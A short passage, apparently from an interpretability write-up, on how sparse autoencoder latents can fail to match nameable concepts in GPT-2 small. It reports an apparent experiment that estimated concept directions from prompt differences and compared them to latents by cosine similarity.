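A property that people can name may also correspond to several features. A network could represent "the letter L" with one feature for the capital and another for the lowercase letter. Two latents that each recovered one of these features perfectly would then have low firing recall for the combined property, and a classification cutoff could reject both.

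The alternative is to estimate the missing directions. Bal did this for 83 concepts in the language model GPT-2 small, taking the difference between the model's average activity on eight prompts about each concept and its average on eight other prompts. Because these estimates are rough, Bal lowered the cutoff to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, but one of the seven matching latents never fired on its concept's prompts. A single latent was also the closest to eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The latent may really mix these concepts, or the estimates may be poor, and we cannot tell which from cosines alone.
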